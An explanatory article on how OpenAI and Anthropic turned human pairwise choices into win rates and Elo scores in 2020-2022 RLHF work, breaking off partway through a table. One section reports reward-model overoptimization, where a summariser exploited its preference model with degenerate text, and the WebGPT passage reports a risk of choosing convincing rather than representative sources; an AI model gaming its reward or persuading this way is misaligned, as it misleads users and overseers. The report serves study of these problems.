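# Win rates and Elo scores in early AI assistant research, 2020 to 2022

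## How choices between two answers become win rates and Elo scores

Between 2020 and 2022, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic built the forerunners of today's AI assistants, programs that summarise documents, answer questions and carry out requests written in ordinary language. To compare versions, they paid people to choose the better of two answers to the same request. OpenAI reported the results as win rates. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which people preferred its answer to another model's. Anthropic mostly used Elo scores, which condense many win rates into one number per model and are named after Arpad Elo, the physics professor who devised the rating system for chess. Much of what the two companies concluded about model size, and about training on human judgments, rests on these figures.

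### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process produces a whole answer. The probabilities depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the models that Anthropic used. They came in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion (52B) parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before, and each was pretrained on 400 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books. The largest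 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175B parameters.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on which weekday 2009 began. A model with further training as an assistant gave the name and the dates of the presidency, then stopped. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

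The easiest remedy is prompting, which means placing text before the user's message to set a pattern for the model to continue. Anthropic's HHH prompt (for "helpful, honest and harmless") consists of 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, totaling about 4,600 words. Supervised fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model's parameters. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model is trained further to imitate those answers. OpenAI used about 13,000 sample requests for this step in its 2022 work.

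Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) only requires people to recognise a good answer, not write one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using Atari games and simulated robots. People compared video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. For language models, people paid to compare outputs, called labelers (or "crowdworkers" in Anthropic's papers), choose between answers to the same request. Researchers use these choices to train a preference model ("reward model" in OpenAI's papers), a language model modified to output a single number that is higher for answers labelers are more likely to choose. The assistant being trained then generates answers to a large set of requests, the preference model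 scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Because the preference model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, researchers usually subtract a penalty from the score based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the assistant's output probabilities have moved from their starting point.

### Why people, and why two answers at a time

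Automatic scores would have been much cheaper than human judgments. The standard one for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) compared ROUGE's choices with those of human labelers. When both summaries came from models with supervised fine-tuning, ROUGE picked the same one as the labeler about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, so ROUGE was not much use for tracking progress as the models improved.

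Ready-made tests with right and wrong answers had a different problem. They suit tasks such as classification and question answering, which Ouyang and colleagues found made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted from its models. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%, and such tasks, like writing a story about a bear at the beach, have no answer key.

That explains the people. Asking them for a choice, when they could have given marks out of ten, was partly a matter of convenience: Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to provide in some domains than absolute scores, and equally useful for learning what they preferred. A labeler who gives marks has to keep the same idea of a "5" through hundreds of answers. One who compares only has to look at the two on the screen. (OpenAI did collect ratings on a seven-point scale as well, but choices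 supplied its main measure.)

Converting choices into win rates and Elo scores can discard how strongly people preferred an answer. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), labelers could mark the strength of their preference, but the researchers counted every choice they kept as one equal vote. A model that narrowly wins six comparisons in ten and badly loses the other four therefore gets the same win rate as one that easily wins six and narrowly loses four.

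### The win rate and the Elo formula

A win rate is measured against a baseline. Stiennon and colleagues used human-written summaries. Ouyang and colleagues used GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning, because its performance was near the middle of the models they wanted to compare. If nearly every model beats the baseline, the win rates are all close to 100% and hard to tell apart. The way answers are displayed can also affect which one labelers choose. Askell and colleagues randomised the position of each model's answer, in case labelers favoured one side, and slowed the text to the pace of the slower model so that labelers could not identify the models by their speed.

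The way ties are counted also affects the win rate. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons where the labeler was unsure. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each side, as today's public leaderboards do. If half of all comparisons are ties and the rest split 60 to 40, dropping the ties gives a win rate of 60%, while counting them as half wins gives 55%.

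Seven models make 21 pairs, and a table of 21 win rates is hard to take in. Elo scores put all seven on one line. If model A has the score $E_A$ and model B the score $E_B$, the predicted win rate of A over B is

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

Equal scores make the exponent zero and the probability one half. A lead of 400 points makes the probability 1/1.1, or about 91%, which is odds of ten to one. The 400 is an arbitrary convention from chess. Solving the formula for the gap shows that a win rate of $p$ corresponds to a lead of $400 \log_{10}\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ points.

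| Win rate of the stronger model | Elo gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 57% | about 50 |
| 64% | 100 |
| 76% | 200 |
| 85% | about 300 |
| 91% | 400 |

The same change in win rate produces a larger change in Elo score when the win rate is closer to 0% or 100%. Going from a win rate of 50% to 60% adds about 70 Elo points, while going from 80% to 90% adds about 140, so the same results can look quite different depending on whether a chart shows win rates or Elo scores.

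Equation 2.1 in Bai and colleagues' paper has the difference in Elo scores in the exponent without a minus sign. If the difference is read in the natural way, as a model's own score minus its opponent's, the equation gives a model with a 100-point lead a win rate of 36%. The equation is correct only if the difference means the opponent's score minus the model's own. This notation error does not affect their results, because the likelihood they give for the actual fit has the correct signs.

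### Fitting the scores

The table above is enough for comparing two models. With three or more, the observed win rates will almost never match any set of scores exactly, so researchers look for the set that comes closest.

Bai and colleagues set out their procedure in an appendix. A labeler holds a conversation with two models at once. At each turn both models produce a reply, the labeler picks one, and the conversation goes on from there. Every pick counts as a win. If A has $N_A$ wins over B, and B has $N_B$ over A, then the logarithm of the probability of those choices, given the scores, is

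$$N_A \log p + N_B \log(1 - p), \qquad \text{with } p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r_B - r_A}}$$

where $r$ is the Elo score divided by about 174. The fraction $p$ is the Elo formula again, written in powers of $e$: each win for A adds the logarithm of the probability that the scores gave to A winning, and each win for B does the same for B. The researchers add up this quantity over all pairs of models and look for the scores that make the total as large as possible. In other words, they choose the scores under which the labelers' actual choices would have been least surprising. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation.

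Suppose labelers prefer A to B in 64 of 100 comparisons, B to C in 64 of 100, and A to C in 70 of 100. The first two results each suggest a gap of 100 points, which would put A 200 points above C. A 200-point gap predicts that labelers would prefer A to C 76% of the time, but they did so only 70% of the time. Maximum-likelihood fitting puts the gaps between A and B and between B and C at about 83 points each. Those scores predict 62%, 62% and 72%, none of which match the observed figures. The predictions do match each model's total number of wins, which is a general property of the method.

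*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces the model behind these scores, now called the Bradley-Terry model, to Zermelo in 1929 and to its rediscovery by Bradley and Terry in 1952. The model gives each competitor a positive strength $\pi$ and sets the probability that A beats B at $\pi_A/(\pi_A + \pi_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^r$ and dividing the numerator and denominator by $\pi_A$ gives $1/(1 + e^{r_B - r_A})$, which is the Elo formula in different units.

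Preference models use it too, and Christiano and colleagues noted the similarity to chess ratings in 2017. For each pair of answers, training tries to minimize $\log(1 + e^{r_\text{bad} - r_\text{good}})$, where $r_\text{good}$ is the score of the answer the labeler chose and $r_\text{bad}$ is the score of the other. Summed over all comparisons, this is the likelihood above with its sign flipped. Askell and colleagues used the same function to fit Elo scores and to train preference models. The Elo fit produces one score per model, while a preference model computes a score for each answer.

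Differences in preference-model scores convert to odds of winning through powers of $e$, while differences in Elo scores are divided by 400 and convert through powers of 10. A one-unit difference in preference-model score therefore equals $400/\ln 10$, or about 174 Elo points, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 73%. A two-unit difference equals about 347 points, or a predicted win rate of 88%. Bai and colleagues call win rates, Elo scores and preference-model scores conceptually interchangeable, which is true of the arithmetic. But the conversion only restates a preference model's prediction in Elo points, and only more comparisons can show whether labelers choose as predicted.

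Chess federations instead adjust a player's rating as results come in. The winner of a game gains $K(1 - P)$ points, where $P$ is the winner's chance of winning under the old ratings and $K$ is a constant. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), which ranks chatbots separately for each user, uses $K = 32$. At that value, the winner of a game between equally rated players gains 16 points. A favourite with a 200-point lead gains fewer than 8 by winning and drops about 24 by losing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains each adjustment as one noisy step uphill on the same likelihood, with $K$ as the step size.

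Updating ratings after every game suits chess players, whose strength changes over a career. A saved copy of a language model does not improve between comparisons, so there is no reason to give late results more weight than early ones. Game-by-game ratings also depend on the order of the games, which *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing models' answers to scientific questions, cites as a reason for preferring the Bradley-Terry fit. Anthropic's Elo scores use the chess scale but not its game-by-game updates.

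### What the fit assumes

The method assumes that quality lies on one scale, that the judges stay the same, and that each comparison is independent of the others. Researchers tested these assumptions between 2023 and 2026 and found that they often do not hold, but the early papers already contain reasons for caution.

If every model has a single score, then labelers who prefer A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, by a margin the formula fixes in advance. Bai and colleagues doubted that real preferences are this consistent. If one answer scores two units above a second, and the second scores two units above a third, they would expect the true gap between the first and third to be less than four units. Circular preferences are a bigger problem, because if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, the fit gives all three models the same score and the scores don't show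 any of these preferences.

Mixing tasks causes a similar problem. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares using one Bradley-Terry scale for requests from many domains to using a single rating for chess, Go and poker. If A is better at code and B at poetry, which one scores higher depends on what the labelers asked for. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives what is probably the fairest reading, that the Bradley-Terry model is deliberately minimal, is useful because it is simple to fit, and involves no claim that human values really are a single number.

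An Elo gap depends on the judges as well as the models. Bai and colleagues say that their pool of labelers changed during the project and probably improved. How carefully people choose also affects the size of the gaps, because random picks pull every win rate towards 50%. To allow for this when training their reward model, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better option is. That caps the win rate at 95%. Anthropic's Elo fit makes no such allowance, so if its labelers chose that way, a model whose answers were always better would end up only about 510 points ahead.

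Independence is the assumption that the data most clearly violate. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) states that the outcome of each comparison must not depend on any other. Askell and colleagues, however, collected three to five comparisons from each conversation, all with the same labeler and topic, and they suspected that weak early replies might affect what could happen later. Ouyang and colleagues had the same problem in training. Their labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per request, and they found the pairs so strongly correlated that a reward model overfitted when they treated each pair as a separate data point.

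The main danger with Elo scores is that they can look more precise than they are. If 1,000 choices came from 250 conversations, four from each, and the four always went the same way, they would provide only 250 independent pieces of evidence. The correct margin of error would then be twice the one calculated from 1,000.

### Why scores from separate studies do not compare

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score leaves each prediction unchanged, so researchers have to choose a reference point. Anthropic's 2022 paper measures win rates against its 52B model after context distillation (training that builds the effect of the HHH prompt into the parameters). *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* centres its scale on 1,500, as leaderboards commonly do. A model that scores 1,500 on one list is therefore not necessarily better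 than a model that scores 150 on another. Similarly, a 70% win rate against human-written summaries can't be compared directly with a 70% win rate against a version of GPT-3.

Shifting two studies' scores so that a shared model scores the same in both makes them comparable only if the gaps between models are also the same size in both. Anthropic's papers suggest that they may not be. In 2022 Bai and colleagues measured context-distilled models of several sizes and got scores closer together than those Askell and colleagues had reported in 2021 for comparable models with the HHH prompt. They attributed this mainly to having dropped top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens when a model generates text. They also thought that the labelers might have changed, or that the labelers' expectations might have changed because most of them had been talking to better models before the second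 test.

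## 2019 to 2021: model summaries compared with human-written ones

Summarising was OpenAI's main test of RLHF before it built general assistants. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Labelers picked the best of four summaries up to 60,000 times for each kind of text. The researchers then compared the model's summaries with human-written ones on 1,024 texts of each kind, with three labelers voting on each text. The model's win rates were suspiciously high, at 96% on the Reddit posts and 84% on the news articles.

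Taking the majority vote of three labelers makes these figures look more extreme than individual choices would. If each labeler independently had an 88% chance of picking the model's summary, the majority would pick it 96% of the time. Even 88% would be a very large lead over human writers for such a small model.

The RLHF model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the text 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. A baseline that copied the first three sentences beat it on 55% of the Reddit posts and 60% of the news articles. Copied sentences are usually accurate, though. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 of the RLHF model's were accurate, compared with 8 from a model with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers had instructed labelers to penalise inaccuracy but had given them no instructions about copying.

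Accuracy doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. It is very easy to check whether a summary is copied, so a labeler who mostly checks for that can work quickly. The researchers had also collected choices continuously while the model trained, which meant that a careless labeler's choices could reach the preference model before anyone noticed the problem. On Reddit summaries, two authors of the paper picked the same option out of four 61% of the time, while an author and a labeler did so only 38% of the time. Random picks would agree 25% of the time. (The 38% comes from a table in the appendix. The main text gives 46%, which the table lists as the agreement between two labelers.)

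Labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary 89% of the time, a lead of about 363 Elo points. They preferred the trained model's summary to the human-written one 84% of the time, a lead of about 288. The 75-point difference predicts that the first three sentences should beat the model's summary 61% of the time, and the actual figure was 60%. These three results fit a single scale almost perfectly, though other results in the paper fit less well. The win rates alone therefore don't show that the labelers were apparently rewarding the wrong thing.

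### What changed in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 paper, tried to get labelers to judge summaries as the researchers would. They stopped collecting choices while the models were training and alternated between sending labelers a large batch of comparisons and retraining the models on everything collected so far. They also worked much more closely with the labelers. New labelers received paid training, where for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later they could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours or discuss disagreements on video calls. The researchers paid labelers by the hour rather than by the comparison, and dismissed the lowest performers.

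Each comparison also took longer. Before seeing the original post, a labeler read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeler then read the post and used a nine-point scale to indicate which of two summaries was better and how confident they were.

The posts came from a collection of about 3 million on Reddit, each with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a short summary by the post's writer. These summaries, called references, served as examples for supervised fine-tuning and as the baseline for win rates. The researchers removed duplicates, posts on certain topics, and forums that a general reader would struggle to follow. They also kept only posts whose references were 24 to 48 tokens long, to limit the effect of length on the comparisons. That left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships.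 OpenAI published 64,832 comparisons in which labelers chose between summaries of such posts.

On pairs of summaries written by one 1.3B supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%. The researchers used this subset because they had judged more of its pairs themselves. On the comparisons behind the paper's main results, labelers agreed with researchers, and with one another, 73% of the time. The margins of error are 2 to 4 points, so labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, which is a great improvement on 2019.

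The pairs of summaries vary widely in how hard they are to judge. If all were equally hard, two labelers who agree 73% of the time would each pick the more popular summary about 84% of the time. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023), which reused the data, gives two examples that 22 labelers judged. For a post about planning a road trip across the United States, the vote was 11 to 11. For a post about dating a married man who still lives with his wife, all 22 chose the same summary. A win rate gives equal weight to picks from both pairs.

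Agreement with the researchers also shows only that the labelers had learned the researchers' idea of a good summary. Gooding and Mansoor cite earlier work in which crowd workers' judgments did not match those of linguistically trained experts. The labelers of 2020 had far more training than a typical crowd worker, but they were trained by machine-learning researchers. This seems a fairly small worry for a task like summarising a Reddit post, but Stiennon and colleagues themselves warn against using researchers' judgments as the gold standard for tasks on which people disagree more.

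### The win rates

Labelers preferred the 1.3B RLHF model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large and about 70% for a 6.7B RLHF model. The 1.3B model's result is more important than the supervised model's, which could be expected to fall below 50% because that model was trained to imitate references like these.

The 61% and the 43% share a baseline, which makes it possible to estimate how the two models would fare against each other. Give the references a score of zero. The formula for converting a win rate $p$ into an Elo lead then gives

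$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.61}{0.39} \approx +78 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 400\log_{10}\frac{0.43}{0.57} \approx -49.$$

The gap is about 127 Elo points, so labelers should prefer the small RLHF model to the large supervised one in about 67% of comparisons.

This holds only if a single Elo scale fits both models and the references. It may not, because thousands of different people wrote the references, and uneven quality among them can make two models look closer than they are. Suppose that a fifth of the references were so bad that either model would always beat them. To reach 61% and 43% overall, the models would then have to win about 51% and 29% of the comparisons with the remaining references. Those rates are 166 Elo points apart, which implies that the stronger model would beat the other 72% of the time on those posts.

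Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, because a summary can win a comparison and still be poor. An overall 7 meant an excellent representation of the post, and a 4 meant an acceptable one with a lot of room for improvement. The 6.7B RLHF model received an overall 7 for 45% of its summaries, against 20% for the 6.7B supervised model and 23% for the human-written references. It beat the supervised models on all four ratings, with the largest gain in coverage.

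It is harder to say how much of this was due to RLHF. The RLHF models learned from thousands of hours of work by trained labelers, while the supervised models learned only from summaries written by Reddit users. In a fair test, labelers would have spent the same amount of time writing good summaries for the supervised models to imitate, but Stiennon and colleagues considered this too expensive.

OpenAI ran a version of that test a year later. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), the same trained labelers wrote summaries of book passages and chose between summaries from a 6B model. Training on 5,000 written summaries plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 written summaries, but training on 10,000 of each worked clearly better than training on 20,000 written summaries. Comparisons were also about three times as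 fast to collect. RLHF therefore seems to have an advantage of its own once a model is reasonably good, but at the smaller scale there was little or no gap when the summaries and comparisons were made with equal care. Some of the gap between 61% and 43% probably came from the quality of the Reddit summaries.

### Correcting for length

The RLHF models wrote longer summaries than the references, staying near the top of the permitted range, and longer summaries can fit more in. To estimate the effect, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices, using the identity of the two models and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. This amounts to the Elo formula with one extra term:

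$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r_A - r_B + b\,\ln(L_A/L_B)\right)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the models' scores, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $b$ measures how much labelers favour length. Once $b$ is estimated, setting the two lengths equal makes the logarithm zero and gives the model's expected win rate if length had no effect.

Correcting for length lowered the RLHF models' win rates against the human-written references by about 5 points, but the 6.7B model still won about 65% of the time. Length also explained about a third of the gap between that model and its supervised counterpart.

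Whether that part should count is partly a matter of taste. A summary that uses 45 of its 48 allowed tokens to include one more relevant fact may well be better. The labelers' instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance and put conciseness fifth, so labelers who chose the longer summary were often following instructions. But the preference model favored length more than the labelers did. In one test, people edited summaries to improve them. When the edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, but the 6.7B preference model scored it higher only 63% to 66% of the time (the paper reports both figures). Studies of AI assistants from 2023 onward found length bias to be a wider problem.

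### Pushing the preference model too hard

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far RLHF could raise a model's preference-model scores before its summaries got worse. With the KL penalty included, the quantity that training tries to raise is

$$R = r - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{RLHF}}}{\pi_{\text{supervised}}}$$

where $r$ is the preference model's score for a summary and the fraction compares the summary's probability under the model in training with its probability under the supervised model it started from. The average of that logarithm is the KL divergence. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point in search of high scores.

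The researchers trained models with different values of $\beta$ against an earlier version of their preference model. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.05, for instance, raised the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with the references. The win rate rose at first as the models moved away from the supervised one, then fell, even though the preference model's scores implied that the summaries should be doing better. With enough optimization, higher scores went with summaries that labelers liked less. In 2022, Anthropic also found a gap between predicted and measured Elo scores in its own models.

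The most extreme model, at a KL divergence of 250, wrote long summaries that still conveyed the rough gist of each post. One Reddit user, a 28-year-old man, had summarised his post by saying that he would like to learn gymnastics. The model's version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ends in a string of abuse and a plea for help. Its summaries of other posts, about a broken fridge or a roommate's rent, repeat many of the same misspelled phrases. Training had produced a formula that the preference model scored highly and that labelers had never had a chance to reject.

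The models behind the main results stopped well short of this, with KL divergences of 18 for the 1.3B model and 14 for the 6.7B model. Rejection sampling is a milder way to use a preference model. It generates $N$ summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the original model is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which grows slowly, from about 3.2 for the best of 64 to about 6.6 for the best of 2,048. The researchers used this method to compare their preference models with ROUGE, the older measure based on shared words. Picking summaries by ROUGE also helped at first, but quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the preference models.

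### Human-written summaries as a yardstick

A model that beats human-written summaries may not have reached human-level skill, as the ratings of news summaries show. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, including the human-written references and the first three sentences of each article.

| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Average overall rating (1 to 7) |
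|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, Google's 11B model, fine-tuned on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human-written references | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7B supervised model trained on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7B RLHF model trained only on Reddit posts | 175 | 5.25 |

The RLHF model's summaries scored close to the references, which is impressive because the model had no training on news and its summaries were much shorter. But the references scored worse than each article's first three sentences, partly because of length. If ratings are adjusted to the references' average length, the first three sentences would still rate about 5.68, slightly ahead of the references.

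In 2019, labelers' preference for copied sentences over the reference summaries had looked like careless labeling, so this time the researchers read a sample of 143 comparisons themselves. Labelers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher in 20 cases, and the references higher by a similar margin in only 7. Of the 20 references that lost, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that wasn't in it. The references were highlights that news sites print beside a story for readers who have already seen the headline, and the dataset leaves the headlines out. The researchers decided that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

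That partly justifies the 2019 labelers' judgments, at least on news. On Reddit posts, however, labelers in 2019 preferred the first three sentences to the writer's own summary 97% of the time, whereas labelers in 2020 rated copied sentences poorly. The later researchers had filtered the posts, but most of the reversal probably came from better instructions and training for labelers.

A win rate against references depends on who wrote them and why. A model that imitated the news highlights perfectly would tie with them at 50% and still lose to a program that copies three sentences. The Reddit references are better, because each writer knew the story and was trying to sum it up. But the writers were unpaid, couldn't revise to meet a labeler's criteria, and were apparently often in a hurry. Wu and colleagues say that these references are often poor summaries of the posts. A win rate of 61%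 or 70% against them means that the models beat a casual Reddit user by the standards OpenAI taught its labelers, but not that they could beat someone paid to write the best possible summary.

### Books and researched answers

OpenAI's two main follow-ups in 2021 compared models with stronger human writing. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books. No model at the time could process a whole book at once, so theirs summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. The test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, which took more than 12 hours on average, and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's on the seven-point scale.

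Labelers rated human-written summaries much higher on average than the model's. The best 175B model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, ratings that labelers sometimes gave human-written summaries too. The model's summaries tended to read like lists of events. They also contained errors caused by the piecemeal method. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the model mistook a request for the heroine's hand in a dance for a marriage proposal, because the passage alone didn't make the meaning clear. This time, labelers were instructed to treat a summary's length as a budget and judge how well the writer had used it, and length then made no significant difference to the ratings.

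Summarising a book is harder than summarising a Reddit post, so the lower result isn't evidence that the 2020 models were worse than their results suggested. But the comparison was also much fairer, because the human writers had read the same book for the same purpose and knew how others would judge their summaries.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, compared a model's answers with two sets of human-written answers. They gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to research questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and quote its sources. They trained it to imitate about 6,200 demonstrations by paid people using the same browser, and trained a preference model on about 21,500 comparisons. The best version was a 175B model that wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the preference model scored highest. Labelers preferred its answers to the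 demonstrators' 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

In Elo terms these are leads of about 42 and 139 points. The 97-point difference between them is not a reliable measure of how much better the demonstrators were than Reddit, because the judges differed. For the comparison with Reddit, the researchers hired new labelers, gave them only brief instructions and removed the model's citations, because Reddit answers rarely have any.

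Nakano and colleagues considered the 56% against the demonstrators the more meaningful figure. In the Reddit comparison, labelers found it hard to check facts without citations, and differences in style could still reveal which answer came from Reddit. Many questions on the forum had received only a few low-effort answers. People also go there for original, simple explanations, which the model had not been trained to write and the labelers had not been asked to reward. The demonstrators used the same tools as the model, followed nearly the same criteria as the labelers, and spent about 15 minutes on each answer.

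A model that only imitates its demonstrators would not normally beat them, so the 56% win rate suggests that the comparisons helped. In a direct test of this, labelers preferred the best-of-64 version to the same model without rejection sampling 68% of the time, while reinforcement learning alone won 58% against that baseline. Using both was hardly better than rejection sampling alone. Labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, about the same rate as for Reddit summaries.

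The 56% measures how convincing an answer was to someone who could see its sources, which differs slightly from how often it was right. Labelers judged whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim, but did no research of their own. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to attract common misconceptions, the best model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. That was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, the model answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues cite this as an example of the model quoting from highly unreliable sources. They also warned that their method encourages a model to pick sources that labelers will find convincing, even if those sources don't fairly represent the evidence.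 They expected this problem to get worse with more capable models.

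## December 2021: Anthropic's Elo scores for model size and context distillation

OpenAI's summarisers and WebGPT each did one kind of task, for which people had already written answers that could serve as a baseline. In Anthropic's test of December 2021, people could type any request. Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 choices between pairs of models, none of which had been trained on human feedback. The HHH prompt, or training that imitated its effect, made the models behave like assistants. There were no human-written answers to compare them with, so the researchers compared the models with one another and fitted Elo scores to the results.

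### The labelers and the prompt

The labelers were US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They held the site's "master" qualification, which goes to workers with a good record. Each labeler talked to two models at once and, after every message, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. The replies appeared in random positions and at the same speed.

Anthropic's short instructions to labelers appear with the full prompt in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, a file that the user jareddk posted on GitHub. Anthropic told labelers to treat the AI like a friend or an expert, warned them that it might invent facts and web addresses, and asked them to check its answers if they could. Labelers who couldn't decide still had to choose, by clicking a smaller A or B button.

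The five main models had 200M, 800M, 3B, 13B and 52B parameters. All of them used the HHH prompt, which two of the researchers, Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan, had written without tuning it to any test. Its 14 conversations cover such things as whether to salt spaghetti water, a famous abstract from string theory, a friend's parenting and a tingling hand. The invented assistant often admits that it isn't sure. When a user asks about a 1996 election in Bangladesh, it recommends Google or Wikipedia, and it offers a tentative answer only after the user mentions having no internet access. (It isn't always so careful. One user credits Thomas Jefferson with writing most of the US Constitution, and the assistant lets this pass, although Jefferson was in France at the time.)

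In 2026, Anthropic described AI assistants in terms of a character, the Assistant, that a language model simulates when it writes one side of a dialogue. On this view, the character's traits largely determine how the AI behaves, and the 14 conversations establish those traits by example.

Anthropic did not test any model without a prompt, because an unprompted model would have been very unlikely to keep to the conversation format or stop at the end of its turn. The scores therefore don't measure how much the prompt improved the answers overall. The closest test compared the full prompt, which had 14 example conversations, with a short prompt that had one. Labelers preferred the models with the short prompt 44% of the time at 13B and 47% at 52B, which gives the full prompt leads of about 42 and 21 Elo points. The extra conversations seem to have helped a little, but the first one may have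 helped much more. Askell and colleagues cite the Elo scores to support their finding that people significantly prefer prompted models, but the scores support only the narrower claim that people somewhat prefer models prompted with 14 examples to models prompted with one.

### From win rates to scores

Each figure below is the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred the model on the left to the fully prompted model at the top. (The published table calls the 13B model "12B" in some places.)

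| | 800M | 3B | 13B | 52B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200M | 34% | 30% | 13% | 16% |
| 800M | – | 40% | 26% | 25% |
| 3B | – | – | 34% | 34% |
| 13B | – | – | – | 45% |
| 13B, context-distilled | – | – | 46% | – |
| 52B, context-distilled | – | – | – | 46% |
| 13B, one-example prompt | – | – | 44% | – |
| 52B, one-example prompt | – | – | – | 47% |

These win rates correspond to Elo leads of about 115, 70, 115 and 35 points for each model over the next smaller one, in order of increasing size.

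If a single scale fits all five models, these steps should sum to the differences found by direct comparison. The first three sum to 301 points, but the direct comparison between the 200M and 13B models gives 330. All four sum to 336, but the direct comparison between the 200M and 52B models gives 288.

Sampling error could easily produce mismatches like these. The table contains 14 pairs of models, so each pair had about 430 comparisons on average. If the comparisons were independent, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of

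$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{430}} \approx 0.024,$$

or 2.4 percentage points, which is about 17 Elo points. Near 13% the standard error falls to 1.6 percentage points, but that is worth about 25 Elo points, because the Elo scale stretches towards the extremes. A sum of three steps has a standard error of about 30 points. The mismatches of 29 and 48 points are therefore nothing unusual.

A maximum-likelihood fit estimates the Elo scores from all ten pairwise results between the five model sizes. The published table doesn't include the number of comparisons for each pair, but weighting the pairs equally should give scores close to Anthropic's. With the 200M model set to zero, this fit gives about 108 for the 800M model, 172 for the 3B, 288 for the 13B and 301 for the 52B.

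| Step | Win rate of the larger model | Elo gap from that win rate | Elo gap in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
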